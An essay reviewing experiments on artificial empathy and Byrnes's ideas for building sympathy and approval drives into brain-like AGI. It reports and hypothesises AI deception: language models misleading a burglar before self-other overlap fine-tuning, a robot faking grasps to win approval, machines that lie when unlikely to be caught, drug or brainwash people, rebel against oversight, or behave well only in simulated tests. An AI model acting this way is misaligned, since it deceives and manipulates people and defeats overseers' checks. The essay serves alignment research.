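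## Experiments that give artificial agents a form of empathy

Artificial agents are useful for testing theories of caring because the program stores each agent's hunger or injury as a number, whereas researchers can't look up how a rat or a person really feels. But a programmer can also copy one agent's hunger straight into another agent's reward, a connection that no brain has. This shortcut can show what an agent does once it cares, but it skips the hard part, which is inferring the other's state from what the agent observes. An experiment bears on the symbol grounding problem only if the agent has to make that inference.

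### Valuing a situation from the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, programmed a simulated robot to judge situations partly as if it stood in another agent's place. They started from deep Q-learning, a standard method in which a neural network, Q, learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They then added a second network, which chooses the robot's actions and learns to predict this quantity:

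β × (r + γ max Q(next situation)) + (1 − β) × γ max Q(swapped situation)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and "max" picks the best available action. In the swapped situation, the robot and the other agent have changed places. The selfishness setting, β, determines how much the robot's own prospects count. At β = 1 the robot is an ordinary Q-learner.

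Suppose the robot can either move close enough to a cat to hurt it or keep its distance. With made-up values, the first option is worth 50 to the robot and the second 48. If the robot were in the cat's place, the first would be worth only 20, because it would be in danger, and the second would still be worth 48. A fully selfish robot moves close to the cat. At β = 0.5, moving close is worth 35 and keeping its distance is worth 48, so the robot stays away.

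In the cat experiment, the robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500 steps, while the cat wandered at random. When they collided, their positions determined which one got hurt. The researchers compared several values of β with an ordinary Q-learner that lost 100 points for hurting the cat. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often, as did the robot with the penalty. The less selfish robots also learned more slowly and survived less well, partly because a selfish robot that injures the cat removes the only danger in the room. They eventually learned to survive without hurting the cat.

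In a second experiment, the robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 point, its second 0.9, and so on, so hoarding was wasteful. The researchers measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals. For example, if the robot has 3 points and the human has 1, equality is 0.5. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the robot took too many batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human did.

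This robot estimates how the cat is doing from its own experience of getting hurt, without being told, which is a simple but real kind of inference. The estimate doesn't fade, because Q learns only from what happens to the robot itself and the imagined swaps never correct it. This has much the same effect as the paused learning in Byrnes's theory.

The program identifies the other agent for the robot and constructs the swapped view, even when the cat is out of sight. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this requires access to the whole simulation. The robot also applies its own rewards to others, so if it gets a reward for plugging itself into the wall, it will predict that the cat would find that rewarding too.

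*EMOTE* (2023) describes a later system that learns to translate another agent's situation into its own terms. In one simple game, it treated the other agent's food pellets as equivalent to its own. In another, the other agent was heading for a door behind a button, and the system sometimes translated the button into a pellet because this movement resembled how it approached its own food. The system can therefore infer what another agent wants from that agent's behaviour, but it can also mistake an object on the way to the goal for the goal itself.

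### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

A creature can know that another is hungry without being moved to feed it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, separated knowing from being moved to help in a simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which has no food and can't act. Each agent has either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. The run ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps.

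The Possessor's reward is the reduction in a quantity called drive, D, which measures how far its body is from the state it needs:

reward = k × (D before − D after)

The constant k only sets the scale. In this task, drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. An agent that restores its own energy therefore earns about 2.94, taking k as 1. To make the Possessor care about the Partner, the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

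D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Feeding a hungry Partner then earns about 1.47. Without the second term, it earns nothing.

The researchers compared four kinds of Possessor, with 20 runs of each. The first couldn't see the Partner's energy and had none of the Partner's drive added to its own. The second could only see the Partner's energy, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. The third had only the added drive, which they call affective empathy, and the fourth had both. Only the third and fourth learned to keep both agents alive. The third passed food often and indiscriminately, while the fourth passed it mainly when the Partner was hungry.

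This result matches the distinction between a torturer and a nurse, who can both read a person's pain but have different motives. However, the researchers largely built the result into the experiment. Their analysis of the task shows that an agent rewarded only for its own energy should always eat, whatever it knows about the Partner. The experiment clearly shows that information without a motive doesn't produce help, but it provides no evidence about where a brain gets the motive.

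The pattern held in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until the other fed it. In one recorded run, an agent collected a pellet, returned to its immobile companion and shared it.

#### Reading hunger from an expression

In these experiments, the simulation gave the agent its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025) withheld this information in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They instead gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed, randomly chosen network computes from the agent's energy level. Both agents use the same network, as members of one species might share facial reactions to hunger.

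The Possessor learns a decoder that recovers energy from expression. It trains the decoder only on itself, by minimizing the average of

(decoded own energy − actual own energy)²

It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and adds half of the estimated drive to its own drive. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the world with five squares.

| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
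|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, no added drive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no added drive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Added drive only | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Added drive, sees the expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Added drive, sees the decoded energy | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

Agents with the added drive did far better than those without it. Training the decoder clearly helped agents that had the drive and could also see the expression or the decoded energy. For agents with only the drive, the ranges overlap so much that training may have made no difference.

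Even with an untrained decoder, pairs with the added drive survived much longer than pairs without it, although the decoder's weights were random and its output wasn't a reading of the Partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and suggest it may have to do with energy being a continuous quantity in this world, since they didn't see it in the simpler food-sharing task. An agent can evidently help its Partner while responding to a number that doesn't measure the Partner's hunger.

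The decoder is the closest thing so far to Byrnes's interoceptive concept finder. It learns from the agent's own body, using a supervisory signal the agent already has, and then responds to someone else's body. The simulation makes this much easier, though. It delivers the Partner's expression to the decoder on a separate channel, so the agent doesn't have to find the right pattern among thousands of unlabeled ones or work out that the hunger belongs to someone else. The agent also sees its own expression perfectly, whereas a baby can't see its own smile. And the Partner can't hide its feelings. If it looked cheerful while starving, the decoder would misread it as doing well.

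In both papers, the researchers chose the weight of 0.5 by hand, so the Partner always counts as a friend.

### Catching pain from a colour

Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, tried to imitate the brain more closely. Their agent has a spiking neural network, whose units fire brief pulses as real neurons do. The task is based on the experiment in which rats free a trapped cagemate. One agent is in a danger zone, where it can collide with a harmful object, and the other is in a safe zone with a switch that opens a way out for the first.

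The researchers first had to define pain. After a collision, the agent's controls stop working properly, so that a command to move right might send it left. The agent predicts where each of its five corners will be after a move and compares this with where they end up:

error = sum of (predicted x − actual x)² + sum of (predicted y − actual y)²

When the agent is healthy, the error is zero, and any error above zero counts as pain. When it moves one 25-unit square left instead of right, each corner is 50 units from where it should be, and the error is 5 × 50² = 12,500.

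An agent in pain turns red, which stands in for a cry or a grimace. About 200 milliseconds later it sees its own colour, while the neurons that made it turn red are still firing. A timing rule then adjusts the connections from the neurons that see red to the neurons that produce it. If the seeing neuron fires d milliseconds before the producing neuron, the connection changes by

+0.25 × e^(−d/10)

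and if it fires d milliseconds after, by

−0.01 × e^(−d/10)

At a gap of 5 milliseconds, the connection strengthens by about 0.15 in the first case and weakens by only about 0.006 in the second. After 100 rounds, seeing red is enough to activate the neurons for producing red. Those neurons then activate the neurons for pain through connections that the researchers fixed in advance.

When the trained agent sees its companion turn red, its own pain neurons fire. Eventually it touches the switch by accident, the companion escapes and turns green, and the shared pain stops. The agent treats this relief as a reward and learns to go to the switch quickly. It doesn't turn red itself, because another group of neurons fires when the agent is in pain but not when it only sees pain. These neurons also let the agent distinguish its companion's pain from its own.

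This agent infers its companion's state from something it can see, and it learns the link much as Carrillo and colleagues think a rat learns to connect squeaks with pain. But red is a perfect sign of pain in this world, and the agent has no other information about its companion. With the same connections, a red box would presumably hurt the agent too, and painting the box green would relieve it as much as rescuing a companion. Feng and colleagues report neither a success rate nor a comparison with an agent that lacks the learned connections, so we can't tell how much those connections contributed.

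Zeng's group has continued this work. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes another model of this kind. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead combines imagining oneself in a situation with a model of what others think.

Researchers can also look for shared neurons in a network after it has learned. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines a small network with two hidden layers of 17 units each. One unit that promotes a "help" action gets input from units that respond to both the network's own distress and its partner's, and from units that tell the two apart. The paper interprets this as a functional analogue of affective empathy. However, as with the shared neurons in a rat's cingulate, the shared units might not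 cause the helping. This is much easier to test in a network than in a rat, because researchers can switch off only the shared units and check whether the network still helps.

### Making "you" and "Bob" more alike in a language model

Language models have no body whose signals could train a decoder. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) therefore changed how such models represent themselves and others. They were inspired by the finding that brain responses to one's own pain and to someone else's overlap more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

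Their method uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers run both prompts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at one chosen layer. They then adjust the model to reduce

the average of (activation for "you" − activation for "Bob")²

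They call this self-other overlap fine-tuning. Nothing in it directly rewards honest answers.

In the test scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where to look, and the researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model directs him to the room with the cheap object. They fine-tuned each model five times from different random starting points and tested each version on 250 examples with new rooms and objects.

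| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These drops are large, and the models lost little general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, Mistral's score stayed about the same, while the other two models' scores fell by less than half a point from just under 9. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral. The final figure is similar but the starting figure is very different, which is a good reason for independent replication.

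The effect carried over to other situations better in the larger models. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in Gemma and CalmeRys but hardly changed in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral still deceived Bob 59% of the time, compared with under 7% for the other two. All three models are far less capable than the best models of 2026, so we don't know whether the method would work on those.

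The paper also describes a game with two simple agents and two landmarks. Only one agent knows which landmark is the real goal, and the researchers first rewarded it for luring the other agent to the fake one. They report that overlap training significantly reduced this deception too.

#### Is the model honest or confused?

A useful assistant constantly has to treat its user's needs as different from its own, but the training pushes it to treat them as the same. If you ask an AI to make you a sandwich, for example, you don't want it to make itself one. Byrnes thinks this problem is so serious that the whole proposal fails.

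Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether their models could still distinguish themselves from others after fine-tuning. In their scenario, the model and a character named Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. The fine-tuned Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time, so the models hadn't lost the distinction.

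But this test is about what Bob believes, while the sandwich example is about what he wants. In the burglar scenario, the model and Bob want the same object, so a model that gave Bob the answer it would give itself would look honest. We could tell such a model from an honest one by giving the model and Bob different goals. Suppose the model is looking for a necklace and Bob is looking for his heart pills, which are in another room. An honest model would send him to the pills, but a model that confused his wants with its own would send him to the necklace.

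Even if the method made the model truly honest, that wouldn't make it compassionate. In this scenario, the honest answer helps a burglar find the most valuable thing in the house. The method gives the model no information about how Bob feels and no reward when he feels better.

#### Would the overlap last?

Byrnes also objects, as he did to Millidge, that prediction errors should gradually remove the overlap unless something protects it. He thinks human brains have special mechanisms that protect it, and that researchers should find out what they are.

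Marc Carauleanu, the paper's first author, agreed that there is an incentive to unlearn the overlap, but he expects stronger incentives to preserve it, in both AI and people. He suggested that when little is at stake, the error may be too small to matter compared with the possible gain from taking a chance on a reward. He said he was fairly uncertain about this.

The reply is weak if the brain learns by anything like the delta rule, because small errors in the same direction add up. The language model results don't help settle the question, because the researchers stopped training before they tested the models. The researchers could test it by training a fine-tuned model further on tasks where it has to keep its own goals separate from other people's, then repeating the burglar questions.

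Byrnes has also worried that if the overlap did last, an AGI could learn to direct its attention to imaginary friends or cartoon characters who are always happy, and find them more satisfying than real people. This is another case of the looking-away problem, and an AGI might be much better at looking away than we are.

### Helping someone out of sight

None of these systems has learned about people from faces or voices and then helped a person it couldn't see. The "human" in the battery experiment was a program that moved at random. Bussmann's robot can take account of a cat it can't see, but only because the simulation gives it the cat's location.

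Yoshida and Man's agents would be a good starting point for such a test. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever the Partner is hungry, and the Possessor has often seen the lamp and the Partner's expression together. The researchers then put up a wall so that the Possessor can see only the lamp. The present decoder would fail because it takes only an expression as input. To pass, the Possessor would need a learned model of its world in which the lamp means hunger, and a decoder that reads the hunger from that model. Ana's brain does the same when she reads Ben's message.

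The researchers could then break the lamp so that it stays on while the Partner eats in plain view. An agent that cares about the Partner should stop bringing food, while one that has only learned to respond to lamps should keep bringing it.

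## How such a drive might be built into brain-like AGI

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, adding one term to an agent's reward was enough to make it feed its partner, because the researchers knew where the program stored the partner's hunger. A brain-like AGI would learn its concepts from experience, so its concept of a frightened person would be one unlabeled pattern among many. Programmers who wanted it to care about that person would have the same problem as the genome, because they wouldn't know in advance which pattern to connect to the reward. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so any design for one is speculative.

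In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that researchers have discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and ask him what to put in the reward function. Their machine is powerful, but it pursues its rewards with no concern for people and lies whenever lying helps. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. Byrnes thinks this would probably end in human extinction, and he looks for the least hopeless plan.

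Byrnes starts from human drives because, if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well. If people can't, he thinks we are in trouble whatever we do. This argument shows only that a human-like machine could turn out well. Byrnes acknowledges that some people make things worse, so programmers would need to know which drives account for the difference.

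Designers couldn't count on a brain-like AGI to pick up good motives by itself. Language models imitate some human social behaviour because they learn from human writing, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to care about people only if its reward function leads it to. He thinks this takes three ingredients: concepts of human emotions with labels that ordinary code can read, a way to make the machine use those concepts when it notices people, and a link from the resulting thoughts to reward.

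### Labels for feelings

Programmers could get the labels by copying the brain. They would give the machine emotions of its own, with an internal signal for each, and a finder like the one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* would learn which concept goes with which signal. The advantage is that the finder would learn what distress is from the machine's own distress, not from how distressed people look. But the machine's feelings would have to be enough like ours for the same concept to fit both. A machine that never gets ill or tired may have little in common with Ben when he is waiting for a scan. The machine might also be able to suffer, which would be a serious problem in itself.

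Programmers could instead use interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent. The machine would watch people for a long time, for example on YouTube, and form concepts of emotions because they help it predict what people do. The programmers would then find and label those concepts, which genes can't do because the genome is fixed before the concepts are learned.

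Choosing the examples is difficult. If the programmers search for "sad" using clips of people who look sad, they may find the concept of looking sad rather than being sad. To avoid this, they would need many clips in which someone hid a feeling and reported it later. The machine would also keep learning, so a correct label might become wrong within months, and Byrnes hasn't solved this dilemma about updating.

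The remaining option is to write the emotion concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects that this doesn't really make sense. It's easy to write a list of emotions, but the concept of fear is useful only because it's connected to shaking voices, dark streets and bad scans, and the machine has to learn those connections.

Byrnes tentatively favors interpretability. Any of these approaches would be easier with a detailed theory of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. He thinks researchers might be able to extract such a theory from a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, with an enormous amount of work.

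### Making the machine think about how people feel

Labelling the machine's concept of fear doesn't help if the machine sees a frightened man only as something blocking a doorway. The only plausible solution Byrnes knows of is to follow the human design. A detector responds to a person, the machine's attention turns to that person, and the code reads whichever feeling concepts become active. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding, because sympathy alone gives the machine a reason to look away from anyone miserable.

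Building the detectors should be easier for programmers than it was for evolution. A newborn's face detector may respond to little more than three dark blobs, while engineers can use ordinary machine learning to train accurate detectors for faces and speech. Byrnes is sure that good enough speech detectors already exist.

Better detectors would still respond only to signs of a person, though. Even a very accurate face detector responds to a film of an actor and misses someone who sends a text message, so the machine's learned concepts would still have to take over from the detectors.

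### Turning the thought into a reward

For the last step, Byrnes suggests showing the machine lots of video of people and rewarding it according to how they seem to feel. This could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because people in a recording can't react to the machine. For Approval Reward, the machine would have to talk to people who can judge it, for example by saying "great!" when it solves a problem they gave it.

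This training has a weakness, which is that people praise what they can see. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which video clips looked better. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Byrnes expects a similar problem with honesty. The person giving approval will sometimes praise the machine when it has been honest and sometimes when it has only seemed honest. Seeming honest predicts that person's reaction better than being honest does, so the machine will probably learn to seem honest first.

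### Changes from the human design

#### Nobody is an enemy

In the simplified formula, reward = F × A × P, a negative F makes another person's suffering rewarding. Programmers could keep F positive, so that the machine would never get reward from spite. Byrnes thinks this may well be a good idea. He isn't worried that the machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could work out that stopping a bully helps the victims.

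A machine with F fixed above zero might be less inclined to enforce rules in general. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests how people come to punish even harmless offences. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can show that she values it too by getting angry at Ella for lying. Carol enjoys the approval she expects from Doris, and her anger treats Ella as an enemy. The machine couldn't be angry in this way, though Byrnes thinks people can sometimes act out the anger without feeling much of it.

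A machine that regards everyone as a friend may also be easy to exploit. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a reason to fake them. The machine would need to be good at detecting faked feelings, and its reward would have to depend on what it concludes the person feels, not on outward signs such as tears.

One commenter doubted that friendship and enmity can be separated, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt. The objection seems wrong about F, which is a number that programmers can limit. But the machine could still treat people as opponents, without hating them, if they were in its way.

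#### Missing emotions

Byrnes is more worried that leaving out a major emotion could damage the machine's ability to read people. If it never feels spite, a detector for spite has no signal to learn from, just as people born unable to feel pain can't learn a detector for pain. He suggests giving the machine a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or using interpretability to label the concept of spite instead.

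Leaving out spite may matter less than he fears, because the formula needs only P, and a machine that feels pleasure and displeasure could learn to read P. Leaving out pain or fear would probably be worse. A machine without fear might underestimate how frightening it is to wait for a scan result, much as patients born unable to feel pain underestimated how painful some injuries were.

#### People before animals

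Appealing animals also trigger human social reactions. Byrnes is inclined to tune the machine to people alone and let it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks most people do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. In many cases, such as farming, it does require sacrifice, so a machine with this design might treat chickens no better than its owners do.

A machine's concern may also be stronger for some people than for others. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* worried about a machine that cares less about people the further they are from it, whether in distance or in ideology. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if concern fell with the square of the distance, and for a ten-thousandth as much if it fell with the fourth power. A machine built for national security could then care sincerely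 about its own side while giving almost no weight to anyone else.

#### Whose approval counts

Programmers could choose whom a machine admires, as parents can't with their teenagers, by training a program to recognise certain people on video and making the machine respond strongly to them. This would give whoever chooses those people a great deal of power. One reader of Byrnes's work liked that the values of a machine that seeks approval could change as human values change. The same reader feared that powerful groups could take control of it, or that it would go along with a majority that supports something evil.

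### Sympathy without restraint

Even if all of this works and the machine wants people to feel good, Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would produce a disaster. A powerful machine might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or even kill us all and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. People have a weaker form of the same motive, and Byrnes suggests that it helped persuade some of them to lobotomize others.

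A small example with invented numbers shows why he adds Approval Reward. A machine is looking after Ben, who is frightened about his scan. It can comfort him, which would make him fairly content (P = 0.3), or secretly give him a drug that would keep him blissful for the rest of his life (P = 1). F is 0.8 throughout. A is 0.5 when the machine thinks about how Ben feels and 1 when it thinks about how he feels about the machine.

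| Plan | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward from Ben as he is now | Approval Reward from Ben afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort him | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drug him | 0.40 | –0.72 | 0.80 |

With sympathy alone, the machine drugs Ben, because drugging him earns a reward of 0.40 and comforting him earns 0.12. But the plan to drug him would horrify Ben if he knew about it, and a machine that imagines his horror gets –0.72. If we add the two rewards, drugging him comes to –0.32 and comforting him to 0.52, so the machine comforts him.

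The last column shows how this can go wrong. Once Ben has taken the drug, he adores everything, including the machine. If the machine cares about the approval it will eventually get, drugging him scores 1.20, and Approval Reward makes the plan more attractive. The outcome therefore depends on whether the machine wants to be the kind of machine Ben would approve of now, or just wants his approval in the future.

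Even if approval works as intended, it has to be strong enough to hold sympathy back. Byrnes himself worries that the machine could follow social norms at every step while gradually shifting them towards mass sedation. He replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He also argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should do some good without taking over. This argument is plausible, but it leaves open how wide that range is and how programmers could find it.

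Too much sympathy could also make the machine look away from suffering. Byrnes compares other people's distress to litter in a park, where someone may pick up one piece but will probably walk away from a dumpster's worth.

### Approval from people with no power

People who seek approval live among others who can catch them misbehaving. Nobody knows whether the desire for approval would still restrain a machine far more powerful than everyone around it. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time and presents both sides as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

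The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because that could happen. Suppose a machine gains 1 point from a lie and loses 100 if it gets caught. If nothing else restrains it, it will lie whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1%, and a superintelligent machine could probably find many such lies. If it also wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

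The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Some ask themselves how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and they don't try to brainwash that figure into approving. Examining his own honesty, Byrnes finds that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Yet he'll happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he's right. So he seems to be protecting his pride in being honest rather than his reputation. A commenter suggested that he might still expect others to eventually agree with him, which is hard to rule out by introspection.

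The pessimist then argues that pride doesn't last without real people to keep it in check, since people with unchecked power often behave terribly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is weak because his government detained political opponents without trial, and he never had anything like the power a superintelligent machine would have over everyone else. The optimist also hopes that if people need occasional contact with others to stay decent, programmers could find the responsible mechanism and change it.

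Byrnes concludes that some kinds of virtue can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way.

#### Pride that starts from something else

He distinguishes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, the people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up to impress them. In the "desire-first" way, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being like them.

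Byrnes would like a machine to acquire honesty in the desire-first way. The programmers would make it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It should then admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in doing the same. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way, and admits the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. He still wants real people involved, since the machine is supposed to share its insights with them.

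The machine he has in mind would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. He currently prefers this to his other ideas, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. A dislike of confusion would lead the machine to tell people the truth only through a kind of cross-talk between thoughts that he can't yet explain. The machine could easily end up loving to understand things without telling anyone what it learns.

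#### Why people might count for as little as birds

One commenter pointed out that we can see that birds have preferences, but we don't choose our lunch to please them. A machine could regard people the same way, as too different from itself for their opinions to matter, and care only about the approval of other machines. Byrnes replied that programmers would have settings to adjust, including some unlike anything in a brain, and that answering the question would require a more detailed plan.

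His own theory makes the worry more serious. In the formula, A reflects how much is at stake, and nothing Ben does could help or harm a machine that controls everything. If A fell to 0.01, Ben's horror at the drug would give the machine a penalty of only 0.007. If sympathy used the same A, it would shrink too, so the machine might ignore Ben.

Programmers could stop the machine from ignoring people by keeping A high for them whatever the stakes, but this could also encourage it to manipulate them. Another reader asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day, and Byrnes answered that A falls. If Zoe will adore Ana no matter what Ana does, Zoe's admiration comes to feel less important to Ana, who looks for someone harder to impress. A machine whose A stayed high would never get tired of easy praise, so it could surround itself with guaranteed admirers or make them. To avoid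 both problems, programmers would probably have to base approval on something other than arousal.

#### Caution in place of kindness

Another commenter thought that a machine might not need social drives to be safe. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AI systems averse to risk, so that they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Such a machine could cooperate with people whatever its goals were.

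Byrnes replied with a case in which a dangerous machine elsewhere will soon destroy everyone unless someone stops it. Suppose the cautious machine has a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels and deals with the threat itself. If it gives honest advice instead, the threat ends only if people follow it. If they would do so less than half the time, rebellion is the better choice however much the machine dislikes risk. The commenter answered that people would let a trusted machine act without checking each plan. Byrnes said that the machine could then do whatever it liked, so people would again depend on what it wanted. The exchange suggests that caution can't fully replace caring about people, though it doesn't show that caution is useless.

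### A sequence of tests

Byrnes says a finished plan would include a test for each of its assumptions, and that he is very far from having such a plan. The following sequence is an illustration, not his proposal. It would start while the machine was still weak, and the programmers would stop at the first failure.

They would begin with the reward itself, because they can record it directly, which nobody can do with Ana. They let the machine read reliable records about a simulated patient, then show it a video of him smiling or crying. Suppose the average rewards are:

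| | He smiles | He cries |
|---|---|---|
| The machine knows he is well | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| The machine knows he is ill and afraid | –0.12 | –0.24 |

The reward averages 0.20 in the top row and –0.18 in the bottom row, so changing the facts while the signs stay the same changes it by 0.38. Changing the signs while the facts stay the same changes it by only 0.10, from an average of 0.06 in the left column to –0.04 in the right. This machine's reward therefore depends mostly on its estimate of how the patient is doing. If the signs had the larger effect instead, the programmers should revise the labels.

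The programmers would then let the machine keep learning among real people and lifelike programs that feel nothing, and measure the two effects again every week. If the effect of the facts shrinks, the drive is coming to depend more on signs.

The next step is to give the machine choices. In a simulated hospital, one patient complains loudly about a trivial problem while another is seriously ill and silent, and the machine has time to treat only one. Neither patient will know who helped, so the machine can't earn thanks. If it cares about the patients, it should treat the silent one after reading their records.

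In the next test, a patient refuses a drug that would make him blissful and grateful. The programmers check whether the machine respects the refusal, even when nobody else would ever find out. They could lower the chance of discovery from 50% to 1% and then to zero. If the machine becomes less respectful as the chance falls, its respect depended on fear of getting caught.

The last test is the least reliable. A capable machine may realise that the hospital is a simulation and behave well until it has real power. The programmers could look at its reward while it is only considering drugging the patient, since that is harder to fake than behaviour. But they can't observe how a machine responds to having power over people if it has never had any.
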